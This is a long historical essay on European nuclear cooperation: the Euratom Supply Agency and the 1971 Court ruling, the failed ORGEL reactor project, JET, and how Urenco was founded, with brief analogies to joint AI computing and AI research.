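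Enriched uranium was different because the only major seller was the American government. For each purchase, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know the user and the purpose, so the Agency could not buy in bulk and share the fuel out. The Agency surveyed users' needs before each negotiation over the American supply limits and took part in setting the terms. France complained that the Agency had let users sign contracts for 20 to 25 years, which used up the American quota quickly. The European Commission answered that users could end these contracts early.

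A conflict between a producer and its customers lay behind the legal argument. France was building its own enrichment plant and wanted the Agency to prefer Community producers when prices were equal. Its partners preferred the cheaper American fuel. In 1959 the Commission turned down a French offer of enriched uranium because of the price. A monopoly buyer could have supported the French industry, but only by making other members pay more.

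### The revision that never came

The drafters had allowed for the possibility that they had misjudged the market. Article 76 required the Council, after seven years, either to confirm Chapter VI in full or to adopt new rules. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964, but the Commission did not propose amendments until that November. New rules required unanimity, and the Council neither agreed on them nor confirmed the old ones.

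In November 1965 the French government told French companies that Chapter VI no longer applied, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971), which advised the Court. France also stopped proposing members for the Agency's advisory committee. The French atomic energy commission then began trading without telling the Agency. Its purchases included 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from the German centre at Kahl, plutonium from Canada, and 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. It also agreed to sell about 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to an Italian research body.

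The European Commission discovered these deals through inspection reports in 1968. The discovery weakened its argument that common supply, inspection and ownership formed a single system in which each part needed the others. France maintained that inspection could work alone, and here it had worked even though the Agency knew nothing about the purchases.

When the case reached the Court in 1971, France argued that the old rules had expired because the Council had not confirmed them in time, and that confirmation would mean nothing if the rules stayed in force without a time limit. The treaty's wording did not settle the matter. Brush notes that the German and Dutch versions clearly kept the rules in force, while the French and Italian versions were less clear.

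The Commission had a good answer based on the voting rules. The Council could confirm the existing chapter by a simple majority but needed unanimity to replace it. The lower requirement made sense only if the chapter was still in force when the Council voted. Otherwise, a simple majority could have revived powers that had lapsed.

The Court ruled against France on 14 December 1971, holding that "it cannot be presumed that provisions of the Treaty have lapsed". It reasoned that the member states had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only if the treaty expressly said so. The Court accepted that the Agency had not created a market price for fissile materials, but found that it had helped to guarantee equal access to American fuel. It also held that rules remain binding even when market conditions make them less necessary. The Court did not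 require proof that France's conduct had harmed anyone. France won only on a minor complaint about its annual mining reports.

The Court said Chapter VI remained in force temporarily until the Council acted. The consolidated treaty still contains the clause under which the Council is to confirm or replace the chapter, so the temporary arrangement has lasted more than 60 years. Intelsat's interim terms also stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, but its dissatisfied members had enough leverage to get a settlement. Most Euratom members could buy fuel freely under the old rules, so they had little reason to compromise with France.

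### Two tests of the Agency's discretion

The 1971 judgment established that the Agency still had its powers but did not settle when it had to use them. In two later disputes over that question, a Portuguese mining company wanted the Agency to intervene in the market and a German utility wanted it to stay out.

The Portuguese company Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) had no domestic customers because Portugal had no nuclear power stations. It sold about 73 per cent of its output to Electricité de France (EDF) under a long-term contract. When EDF decided against further long-term contracts and market prices fell below ENU's production costs, unsold uranium piled up. In October 1987 ENU asked the Agency to use its right of option on 350 tonnes.

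The Agency agreed that the problem was serious and tried to persuade European utilities to take the uranium, but none did. In December 1990 ENU asked the Commission to order the Agency to act and to stop utilities from importing freely while Portuguese uranium remained unsold. The Commission acknowledged receipt but did not issue a decision.

ENU won its first case on procedural grounds. In the European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the judges treated years of sympathetic letters from the Agency as an implied refusal. The Commission had therefore broken the treaty by failing to rule on ENU's appeal within a month. The judgment required only that the Commission give a decision, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993) rejected ENU's requests. ENU challenged the rejection and lost in 1995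 and again on appeal in 1997. The courts held that the treaty did not guarantee a Community producer a market or require the Agency to block cheaper imports to protect one.

In the German dispute, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a nuclear power station operator, negotiated to buy natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels under a contract that went through the simplified procedure. It sent the contract to the Agency on 25 November 1993, and the Agency received it on 29 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994). By then, the Agency had to sign or refuse a contract within ten working days and could no longer approve it by silence.

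The Agency took longer because it wanted to know where the uranium came from. The source was the former Soviet Union, whose cheap exports had come to concern the Agency. In January 1994 the Agency agreed to conclude the contract only if the uranium came from elsewhere. Lippe-Ems had found a willing seller at a price it liked, and this condition effectively removed the reason for the deal.

The company had a plausible objection under the treaty. Article 65 lets the Agency choose where imported uranium comes from only if the user gets terms at least as good as those in its order. But Article 61 lets the Agency decline an order when there are legal or material obstacles. The Agency relied on its policy of diversifying supplies and on an agreement with the Soviet Union that required nuclear trade to be at market-related prices.

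The European Commission rejected Lippe-Ems's appeal. It denied that Chapter VI was incomplete law or that the European Economic Community's trade rules limited the common supply policy, and held that the Euratom treaty's special rules took precedence. The company then challenged the delay, the diversification policy and the Agency's treatment of prices in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1997), and appealed in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1999), losing both times. The courts gave the Agency broad discretion over economic and nuclear policy and would intervene only if the Agency made an obvious error or misused its powers.

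The two disputes gave the Agency wide discretion over whether to intervene. It did not have to rescue a producer when uranium was cheap, but it could stop a utility from relying too heavily on one cheap source. The Agency could therefore use its signature to control where fuel came from, even though it no longer allocated fuel.

### Reducing dependence on Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made diversification politically urgent. In its report on that year, the Euratom Supply Agency (2023) wrote that it had used "both its legal prerogatives and soft powers" to protect supplies. The soft powers include advice and market information. World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary* reports that new statutes in 2008 gave the Agency a nuclear market observatory.

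The Agency published its latest annual report in July 2026. The table uses its figures for 2025, as reported in World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* and by S&P Global. Earlier figures come from vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. A separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment.

| Russian supply to EU utilities | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
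|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, tonnes | 3,419 | 2,185 | 2,346 |
| Share of natural uranium | 23.5% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Enrichment, million SWU | – | 2.45 | 2.74 |
| Share of enrichment | – | 23.6% | 22.6% |

Russian uranium deliveries fell by 36 per cent in 2024, then rose by about 7 per cent in 2025. Russian enrichment deliveries also rose in 2025, but their share fell because European plants delivered much more. The clearest progress was at the Russian-designed VVER reactors in several EU countries, whose operators all had contracts for fuel from other suppliers by the end of 2025.

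It is hard to tell how much of this the Agency caused. Utilities had their own reasons to distrust Russian supplies, and the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits them and other companies with much of the progress. The approval power also works slowly, because the Agency reviews new contracts while deliveries continue under contracts it approved years ago. The Agency has even less control when a utility pays a Russian plant to enrich uranium the utility already owns, because under the processing exemption the operator only has to notify the Agency.

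In May 2025 the Commission announced a stronger approach in its roadmap for ending Russian energy imports, which envisaged trade measures on enriched uranium and restrictions on the Agency's approval of new contracts for Russian nuclear material. By August 2026 it had not made a formal proposal. Abnett and Crellin reported in *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments* that officials expected opposition from Slovakia, Hungary and France. France had built its own enrichment industry partly to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly, yet Russia supplied 39 per cent of its enriched uranium imports in 2025. Kunitsyna (2026), writing for the Russian outlet Vesti, reported that in December a Commission spokesperson said only that work was continuing.

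### A dead letter or a reserve power?

There is a strong case for calling Chapter VI's allocation system a dead letter. Buyers have negotiated their own natural uranium contracts since 1960, and the Agency did not buy the Portuguese uranium even when the producer pleaded with it to do so. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* lists a staff of 17, which is enough to review contracts but hardly enough to run a fuel business for the continent.

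The power to approve contracts has had effects, however. The Agency was using it against Russian-origin uranium in 1994, long before the war in Ukraine. The 1971 judgment kept the legal monopoly in force, which preserved a means of controlling imports that the members might have struggled to create during a crisis.

The Agency's power still depends on political support. Article 53 lets the Commission issue directives to the Agency, so the Commission could arguably tell it to stop approving new Russian contracts without every government's agreement. The Commission's long delay in doing so suggests that the main obstacle is expected resistance from governments and utilities that still want the fuel.

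Nobody has yet tested the Agency's power to share out fuel in a severe shortage, which is what the drafters designed it for. Pooled access to computing power would also matter most in a shortage. In a fuel shortage, members with large stocks or their own plants would have to let a small agency in Luxembourg decide how much fuel their utilities received. France refused to follow the Agency's rules in the 1960s, when fuel was plentiful and compliance would have required a much smaller sacrifice.

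## Why Euratom's joint reactor research lost to national programmes

The six governments gave Euratom a research budget and laboratories as well as the Supply Agency. Its Commission hoped to use them to develop a power reactor that would belong to the whole Community. Ten years of work produced a test reactor but no power station. By 1969 the members were relying on national programmes, and their utilities were turning to American designs.

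### What the six pooled

The treaty allotted 215 million units of account, each worth one US dollar, to research for 1958–1962. The budget for the second five-year programme began at 425 million and later rose to 430.5 million, according to *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995), which the Commission published.

Part of this money paid for the Joint Research Centre. Euratom dropped the idea of a single new centre and set up four establishments at or beside national research sites, which saved time and money. It also wanted the French centre at Grenoble but could not agree terms with the French government, so France hosted none of the four.

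| Site | Host country | Main work | Allocation for 1963–1967 (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra | Italy | General nuclear research, especially the ORGEL reactor | 75, plus 57 for ORGEL |
| Karlsruhe | West Germany | Plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium | 28 |
| Petten | Netherlands | Testing materials in a powerful research reactor | 27.5 |
| Geel | Belgium | Precise nuclear measurements | 11 |

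More than half of Euratom's research money over the ten years, about 350 million units of account, went to outside bodies. Most of this paid for "contracts of association", under which Euratom staff joined a project at a national laboratory and the Community paid an average of 40 per cent of the cost. Much of the joint budget therefore supported work that national agencies were already leading.

The joint budget was small compared with national spending. According to the Commission's 1968 White Paper, summarised in Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), members gave Euratom less than 12 per cent of what they spent on nuclear research. Their contributions over ten years roughly equalled their spending on national programmes in 1967 alone. France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent of the joint budget, or about $26 million a year during the second programme, and Italy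 paid 23 per cent, or about $20 million a year.

The gap in staff was similar. The Joint Research Centre planned to employ 2,530 people by the end of 1967. The French atomic energy commission had more than 30,000 that year, though this included staff on its weapons programme.

Jules Guéron, Euratom's research director, estimated that taking a completely new type of reactor from first experiments to a working power station would cost at least 400 million units. That was nearly the whole budget of the second programme, which Euratom had divided among 18 objectives.

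### A reactor that no member was already building

Splitting uranium atoms release fast neutrons. In most reactors, a material called a moderator slows these neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other uranium-235 atoms, and a coolant carries away the heat to generate electricity. Ordinary water can do both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor moderated with it can run on natural uranium and its owner does not need American enriched fuel.

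Heavy water is awkward as a coolant because it needs high pressure to stay liquid at useful temperatures, which makes leaks harder to prevent. ORGEL, named after the French for "organic" and "heavy water", used heavy water only as a moderator and cooled the fuel with an organic liquid that left the reactor at about 400°C. This liquid needed much less pressure, so the designers hoped to use cheap materials and methods from the oil industry.

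The organic liquid absorbed neutrons and damaged the zirconium alloy that other reactors used to encase their fuel, so Euratom's engineers had to develop a denser fuel, uranium carbide, and a casing of aluminium strengthened with alumina. *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971) reports good progress on both. Leny and Orlowski had been the project's director and deputy director, so they had reason to defend the design.

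By 1959, the French atomic energy commission was studying a heavy-water reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, and the German company Siemens was working on another cooled by heavy water. Euratom tried to unite these efforts behind one design and failed. That year it chose ORGEL, a version of the heavy-water reactor that neither country was developing.

This choice reduced the risk of competing with members' own projects. It also meant that no national agency or large manufacturer depended on ORGEL's success. France approved, but German industry argued that a publicly funded body should not develop power reactors. The West German government had reservations about the project from the start and later opposed it.

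### ESSOR arrives too late

The engineers needed a test reactor, called ESSOR, to try out full-size ORGEL fuel assemblies. They urgently requested test facilities in 1960, but the Commission did not decide to build ESSOR until October 1962. In the meantime, it asked the bidding companies to form multinational consortia, paid for two preliminary designs and then ordered more detailed studies. It also considered installing test equipment in existing reactors instead.

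Construction of ESSOR began at Ispra in 1963. The reactor achieved a chain reaction in March 1967, within 20 days of the date set in 1962, but did not reach full power until 19 June 1969. Governments had capped Euratom's staff just as it needed a team to run the reactor, and rising prices had used up money meant for starting it. Leny and Orlowski estimate that various kinds of resistance delayed ESSOR by at least three years.

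In December 1968, before anyone had formally proposed ending ORGEL, the Council of Ministers refused to let the engineers start ESSOR's organic cooling circuits. ESSOR therefore reached full power with equipment for testing Cirene, an Italian reactor design, but none in service for ORGEL. Euratom abandoned ORGEL 11 days later. Leny and Orlowski put the project's total cost at no more than 150 million units, including staff.

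### Who would have bought it?

ORGEL's customers would have been electricity companies. Euratom presented the reactor to them and to manufacturers at Ispra in October 1965, but Guzzetti notes that the industry had made its basic investment decisions years earlier. West German representatives said the claims for ORGEL would be "far more credible" with industry's support.

The Commission then offered to pay manufacturers for a detailed design of a 250-megawatt ORGEL power station. Only the consortium that had built ESSOR replied. It submitted its design in December 1968 at a price that Leny and Orlowski considered fair for a prototype, but the station's electricity would have cost more than electricity from a large station of a proven type.

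The fuel was also expensive because nobody was mass-producing it. Its price could fall substantially only if several stations used it, so the first buyer would have had to pay more and trust that others would follow. Utilities could avoid this risk by choosing an American light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water and enriched fuel. By October 1969, light-water reactors totalling 82,000 megawatts were operating, under construction or on order worldwide.

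### Rival designs and American competition

National rivalry weakened the joint programme. Euratom built another research reactor at Ispra, called ECO, partly in the hope that members would concentrate their heavy-water experiments there. It was ready in December 1965, two years late. By then France had begun building a similar facility. Italy had lost interest in ORGEL after choosing to build Cirene, and Belgium had no interest in heavy-water reactors.

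A reactor programme could still succeed with several competing designs. *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (DeLeon, 1976) found that the most successful countries typically developed more than one type. Reactors spread widely where government agencies, utilities and manufacturers worked closely together. ORGEL had a public developer and a few interested manufacturers, but no utility committed to using it.

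American competition explains more, because it also defeated projects that a single government controlled. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not have to share contracts among six countries or get six governments to agree, but it still cancelled its own project for a heavy-water reactor with organic cooling. It launched the project in July 1964 and ended it in March 1967 despite excellent technical results, because of budget pressure and because a boom in light-water orders had left it short of qualified staff.

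France also gave up its natural-uranium power reactors in 1969, a decision covered in newspaper articles collected in CVCE's *The causes of the failure*. France's national electricity company chose American technology, and a French company, Framatome, built the reactors. In West Germany, AEG and Siemens merged their nuclear businesses into a company that soon competed with American manufacturers. National programmes therefore did better than Euratom partly because they could adopt American designs and still give the work to national companies.

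Heavy-water reactors survived competition from light-water reactors in Canada, which concentrated almost entirely on them. By 1969, reactors of Canada's CANDU design totalled about 6,000 megawatts in operation, under construction or firmly planned. ORGEL might have found a similar market if it had been faster and better funded, but it would still have needed at least one member to commit to a series of stations, and no member made that commitment.

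### Fair return, de Gaulle and the veto

According to Guzzetti, Italy and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) demanded a "fair return", meaning that each country should get back roughly what it paid in, through contracts or investment on its territory. They feared that France and West Germany, with their larger nuclear industries, would profit most from joint research. France replied that contracts should go to the most experienced firms and that the smaller countries would gain knowledge.

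Both sides had a reasonable argument. Knowledge is worth less to a country without an industry that can use it, but awarding contracts by nationality can raise costs and delay work. By 1961 Euratom had to apply fair return to each project as well as to the whole budget. A procedure introduced in 1962 made awarding contracts extremely slow, and ORGEL's outside research contracts eventually stopped.

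However, fair return also helped keep ORGEL going. When ministers revised the second programme in 1965, they moved 34.8 million units from other projects to Ispra, for ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. Guzzetti sees this as Italy securing its fair return. The principle can explain some of ORGEL's delays, but not why no utility wanted the reactor.

French policy under Charles de Gaulle weakened Euratom more generally. In 1961 Étienne Hirsch, the French president of its Commission, asked for information about French nuclear installations, believing the treaty entitled him to it. De Gaulle refused, citing defence secrets, and then replaced Hirsch with the Gaullist Pierre Châtenet. Guzzetti says the settlement of this dispute established that every important Council decision had to be unanimous. But the treaty had required unanimity for research programmes from the beginning.

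ORGEL's best chance of outside support was to collaborate with the American project, but the six member governments had to agree and took too long. In September 1964 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, proposed that the two projects collaborate. Euratom took five months to send a provisional reply. Member governments then argued over a draft agreement for 22 months, until the Americans cancelled their project. Guzzetti blames opposition from France, which did not want to give American competitors access to European heavy-water technology.

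Yet in November 1968 the French research minister, Robert Galley, included ORGEL in a list of joint activities that France would continue to support, according to *The European nuclear crisis* (Gérard, 1969). West Germany opposed ORGEL itself more consistently than France did, because its industry wanted to lead reactor development.

### From five-year plans to optional projects

The budget dispute began well before the second programme ended. In 1964 the Commission asked for another 50 million units to cover rising costs. At a meeting in May 1965, France accused Euratom of spreading its money too thinly, West Germany wanted industry to take the lead, and Italy and the Benelux countries wanted to build American reactors quickly. The Commission eventually received 5.5 million. Long arguments over annual budgets also forced it to start 1965, 1966 and 1967 on month-by-month funding.

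The second programme expired at the end of 1967 without a successor. Under the unanimity rule, any government could block a new programme without harming its own national one. The six member states could agree only on a one-year budget for 1968.

Ministers also nearly failed to agree on a programme for 1969. Galley's list would have kept only 35 to 40 per cent of the research centres' staff. Three days before he presented it, news emerged that West Germany and the Netherlands had joined Britain in developing centrifuge enrichment outside Euratom. On the night of 20 December, after long talks, ministers agreed on 120 million francs for a joint programme. The five members other than France added 120 million for "supplementary" projects.

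Together these sums were worth about $48 million, compared with an average of $86 million a year under the second programme. The supplementary projects let governments pay only for work they wanted. The Dutch and West Germans, for instance, financed the Petten reactor by themselves. This prevented one unwilling member from stopping everyone else, but it made long-term planning harder. The Council did not adopt another multi-year programme until February 1973.

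The Joint Research Centre survived by taking on other work. *Joint Centers to Seek Outside Funds*, in The Scientist, reports that its Ispra site later concentrated on solar energy, nuclear safety and reactor design, but that national programmes often surpassed it.

### JET, a joint project without a market

Euratom did much better in research on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the late 1950s, scientists did not expect commercial fusion power for a long time. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) records that experts advising the new Community called fusion "the typical long-term research field where a common effort is particularly desirable".

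National fusion programmes were young, and fusion had no industrial applications to compete over. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the treaty had set aside 3.5 million units for a fusion laboratory at the Joint Research Centre, but Euratom chose to work mainly through existing national laboratories. It signed its first contract of association with the French in 1959, and by 1962 it had others in Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands. Donato Palumbo, an Italian physicist, ran the programme from 1958 until 1986, which gave it a continuity that ORGEL lacked.

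Fusion research continued through the crisis of the late 1960s. In 1978 the Community founded the Joint European Torus, or JET, to build a large doughnut-shaped fusion machine. Governments had argued for about two years over which country would host it before they chose Culham in England, so national rivalry persisted even in research far from commercial use. JET began operating in 1983. In 1997 it briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, a record at the time, though less than the power used to heat the gas.

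JET had to succeed only as an experiment, while ORGEL had to produce electricity at a price that utilities would accept. They were also organised differently, because fusion research gave national laboratories a direct share in the work from the start. This makes it hard to tell from JET alone whether the lack of a market explains their different outcomes.

Euratom also used contracts of association to support research on fast reactors, which can produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Its second programme gave this research 73 million units, compared with 31 million for fusion. But the industry expected fast reactors to reach the market in the 1980s, and the members never built a Community fast reactor. France developed its own prototype, Phénix. The conference paper *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* describes how Euratom gave up its ambition to create a commercial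 reactor and turned to research such as fusion.

Sharing work with national laboratories was therefore not enough to keep a project joint once members expected to sell the results. A European AI laboratory that tried to build frontier models would resemble ORGEL more than JET, because private companies already sell such models.

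## How Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco

In late November 1968, while Euratom's members were fighting over its research budget, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed with Britain on principles for enriching uranium together. Each of the three had developed its own gas centrifuge in secret, but none had a commercial centrifuge plant. Western Europe's utilities still got most of their enriched fuel from the United States, and Euratom's plan for a joint enrichment plant had failed more than ten years earlier.

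### Three secret programmes

The secrecy began at American request. A centrifuge plant needs far less electricity than a gaseous diffusion plant, so it is cheaper to run and easier to hide. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the US government, estimated that a small centrifuge plant for making bomb material would need four megawatts, while a diffusion plant would need hundreds or perhaps thousands. According to Burr (2015), who published the American records, the company concluded that even a country with little industry could produce such material in about eight years with help from a more advanced one.

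American officials worried most about West Germany, which they thought had the world's most extensive centrifuge programme. West German scientists published much of their work, and Brazil had obtained three small centrifuges from West Germany. In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy. Britain had already classified its research. West Germany announced in October that it would do the same, and the Netherlands followed in March 1961. The governments never put this "gentlemen's agreement" into a treaty.

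Some officials saw drawbacks. Karl Carstens of the West German foreign ministry feared that secret research would look like weapons research. Arthur Hartman of the US State Department expected German companies to suspect Washington of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. They would have had some reason to, since John McCone, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, privately suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel to discourage newcomers. Hartman instead proposed an internationally controlled plant, roughly what the three countries built in the 1970s.

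By 1968 British engineers had concluded that their centrifuge would enrich uranium more cheaply than diffusion, and Britain stopped developing the older method. The Dutch team, under the physicist Jaap Kistemaker, could afford only half the machines it had planned for a test that year, and in December a gas leak apparently destroyed all 70 at once. According to Bannink's 2020 history of Urenco in the anti-nuclear newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*, the Netherlands hid the accident from its negotiating partners.

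### What each government wanted

Britain wanted to join the Common Market, but France had vetoed its entry in 1963 and 1967. Harold Wilson's government used advanced technology to strengthen its case for membership. Schrafstetter and Twigge (2002), in *Spinning into Europe*, found in the official papers that Britain also hoped to weaken France's relationship with Bonn and its leading position in Europe by limiting the project's other members to West Germany and the Netherlands.

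The three governments said publicly that they had kept the membership small so they could start quickly. In a joint statement in December 1969, printed in Hansard, they said they were open to other partners and mentioned informal talks with Italy and Belgium, neither of which joined.

Britain also had a commercial reason. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, told Parliament that demand for enriched uranium was growing fastest in Britain and that centrifuges could meet it at a price competitive with the American price.

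This plan caused trouble with Washington because Britain had exchanged centrifuge research with the United States in the early 1960s and had no right to pass secret American data to the Dutch and the Germans. British officials believed their design contained no such data. In *More on Centrifuge History*, a summary of work by the historian John Krige, Wellerstein (2012) writes that the Americans disagreed and threatened to end future exchanges unless they could check the design. After talks in London and Washington in 1969, the United States let the project go ahead. Krige (2012) argues in *Hybrid knowledge* that British and American engineers had developed the centrifuge together, so each country's contribution was unclear and both could claim it. A government that brought AI research to a joint project after years of working with American laboratories could face a similar claim.

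West Germany wanted a secure supply of enriched uranium, but building a plant at home would have revived fears of a German bomb. Through the joint project, it could have a third of the business. West Germany put its pilot plant at Almelo, across the Dutch border, for what Bannink calls political reasons.

The Americans wanted West Germany to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the West German government disliked, and this gave them a reason to tolerate the arrangement. British officials privately warned the Americans that centrifuges might help other countries make bombs. Wellerstein reports that the Americans trusted secrecy and export controls to prevent this. Britain, which hoped to profit from the machines, did not press the point.

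The Dutch probably wanted partners to share the cost. They had large companies behind them, including Philips and Shell, but had lacked the money for a full-size test. Their centrifuge had a reputation as the best of the three designs, which gave them a strong reason to keep quiet about the accident.

According to Bannink, several European governments also wanted their own enrichment because the United States did not let customers reprocess American-enriched fuel to extract plutonium for fast reactors. Bannink argues that European enrichment also kept open a route to nuclear weapons. The technology can be used that way, but this doesn't show that the Dutch or West German government intended to do so.

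### What the treaty required

Under the treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), the Joint Committee of the three governments controls exports and secrets. It also approves the sites of major plants, the ownership of the joint companies and any research that the governments fund together, and it can issue directives that the companies must obey. Each government can veto any of these decisions because they must be unanimous.

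Article III bars the three governments from carrying out, promoting or assisting commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a centrifuge research programme with a commercial aim must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. If they decline, the government can go ahead alone, but it must then offer the companies the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using the results itself. The article does not restrict other methods of enrichment.

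Members gave up national alternatives and in return got a claim on supply. The companies must try to meet every enrichment order from the three countries, even if this means building more capacity. They can't refuse an order if the customer's country provides any extra finance needed that the companies and the other governments won't. A member therefore can't use its veto over the partnership to deny fuel to a partner's reactors, though the partner may have to pay towards the extra capacity.

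In Article VI, the governments promise not to let anything from the project help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The promise covers West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain, because it exempts countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article VI also bans the joint companies in all three countries from producing weapons-grade uranium for weapons.

Euratom's safeguards covered the plants in the Netherlands and West Germany. Britain was still outside Euratom, so it used its own system of accounting for nuclear material. Officials were to consult and exchange visits to make sure each country's procedures worked. Any safeguards a member had agreed with the IAEA also applied.

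The treaty provides for arbitration if the governments disagree about its meaning, but any of them can block it on security grounds. An arbitrator could settle only legal questions, and could hardly overrule a government that had used its veto within the rules. No member could give notice to leave until July 1981, ten years after the treaty took effect, and it then had to wait another year. Its duties of secrecy and peaceful use would continue after it left, at least until the governments agreed on replacements. Intelsat's members, by contrast, could leave on three months' notice.

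### Consulting the European Commission

West Germany and the Netherlands could not sign until they had consulted the Commission. Article 103 of the Euratom treaty required members to send the Commission any draft agreement with an outside country on nuclear matters. The Commission had a month to object to clauses that would impede the treaty. If it objected, the member could not sign until it had resolved the objection or complied with a ruling from the Court of Justice.

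The Commission accepted the two governments' explanations on 18 February 1970, according to *Federal Republic of Germany-Netherlands-United Kingdom* (1970), a note published by the American Society of International Law. The three countries signed the agreement two weeks later. It left Dutch and West German duties to Euratom unchanged (Article X) and required a review if Britain joined Euratom (Article XIV).

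The consultation under Article 103 protected Euratom's existing rules, but the Commission could not use it to insist that the project belong to Euratom or admit the other four members. West Germany and the Netherlands could therefore take the most commercially promising part of nuclear research outside the Community, as long as they respected Community law.

### Governments above, a company below

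The partnership had two layers, and a country could have different representatives in each.

| | Government supervision | Commercial management |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Joint Committee | Joint companies and their boards |
| Who takes part | One representative of each government | Shareholders from each country, holding a third each |
| Balance of power | One vote each, with unanimity | Equal numbers of directors from each third |
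| Main business | Safeguards, secrecy, exports, plant sites, changes of ownership | Customers, production, finance, expansion after the first stage |

Voting on the committee and owning shares were most clearly separate in West Germany, where the government had the vote and a company called Uranit held the shares. Britain's shareholder was its state Atomic Energy Authority and later British Nuclear Fuels. The Dutch shareholder, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, began as a partnership between the state, which owned 55 per cent, and five industrial companies.

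At first the governments also supervised part of the business. Until the plants' total capacity reached 350 tonnes of separative work a year, the committee had to approve any clause with major financial consequences in the companies' main contracts. A tonne is 1,000 separative work units, and 350 tonnes a year would fuel about three large reactors. The companies decided on any expansion beyond 350 tonnes. Today the committee is not involved in day-to-day operations, according to Urenco's *Governance*, though the company's managers meet it periodically.

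This division let the companies sell enrichment without needing three governments to agree on every price. It worked less well when a sale also raised questions of foreign policy, as in the case of Brazil.

### Three designs and three national plants

The partners committed themselves before they knew which centrifuge was best. They had made a joint technical study before agreeing on the project in March 1969, but secrecy limited what they could exchange. Benn admitted that December that the partners would not know which direction research should take until they could share more. They began pooling their technology only in September 1971, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1972).

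Meanwhile, each country built its own pilot plant. The Dutch plant started at Almelo in November 1970 with a capacity of 25 tonnes a year. The German plant next door added 5 tonnes in October 1972, and Britain opened a 14-tonne test plant at Capenhurst that year. The governments had hoped for 50 tonnes at each site during 1972.

Centec, the joint company that coordinated research, had a committee to compare the designs. In 1973 it rejected the Dutch centrifuge. The Dutch plant at Almelo continued with a German one, and the Netherlands kept its one-third share of the partnership. Equal shares probably made the decision easier for the Dutch to accept, because their stake did not depend on whose design was chosen.

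The plants took much longer to merge. Under the 1969 plan, the joint enrichment company would normally have held at least 51 per cent of each one. In practice, according to Bannink, Urenco Ltd sold enrichment on behalf of plants that remained more or less national. Commercial plants opened officially at Capenhurst and Almelo in the autumn of 1977. West Germany got its own plant in 1985, at Gronau, near the Dutch border.

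In August 1993 Urenco Ltd became the owner of all three plants and absorbed Centec. The British, Dutch and German shareholders then held equal shares in each plant. This was 23 years after the treaty and 16 years after the first commercial plants opened, so for much of its history Urenco had joint rules and joint sales but was not a single industrial business.

### The Brazil contract

West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell nuclear reactors to Brazil, and Urenco contracted with the Brazilian state company Nuclebras to supply enriched uranium. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The uranium was unsuitable for bombs, but reactors turn some of their fuel into plutonium, which Brazil might later extract.

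The companies could negotiate the sale, but exports outside the three countries needed the Joint Committee's approval, so the Dutch government could block the sale. It faced strong opposition in the Netherlands, including in parliament. On 4 March 1978, the treaty's eighth anniversary, between 45,000 and 50,000 people demonstrated in Almelo against expanding the plant, many of them because of the Brazilian contract.

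West Germany wanted fuel for the reactors it was selling to Brazil, and Britain stood to supply some of the uranium from Capenhurst. In January 1978 Brazil accepted a condition on any plutonium it extracted from the fuel. It would store the plutonium under an IAEA scheme or, if none existed by then, under terms agreed with the three governments, as a British minister explained in Hansard. This satisfied Britain, and when an MP asked that March whether it would block the sale, Benn answered, "There is no need for a veto" (Hansard, 1978).

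Negotiations were still going on in May, when another British minister described "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, West German and Brazilian governments, according to Hansard. In June Benn was asked whether the partners would suspend the contract during an international review of nuclear fuel technology. He replied that deliveries would not begin until after the review anyway, according to Hansard, so the governments had time to bargain.

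The Netherlands reached agreement with Brazil on 1 September and with West Germany three days later. The Dutch government's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1978) contains the notes exchanged in Bonn. The notes placed the uranium under an existing safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA, which ruled out use in explosives. West Germany needed Dutch agreement before it could let Brazil re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands or material produced from it. It also had to tell the Dutch how Brazil would guard the material and seek their agreement to any changes.

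The Dutch thus gained a lasting say over where uranium enriched in the Netherlands went, and their partners kept the contract. The re-export condition applied only to this uranium, which was easy to distinguish while the plants were still national.

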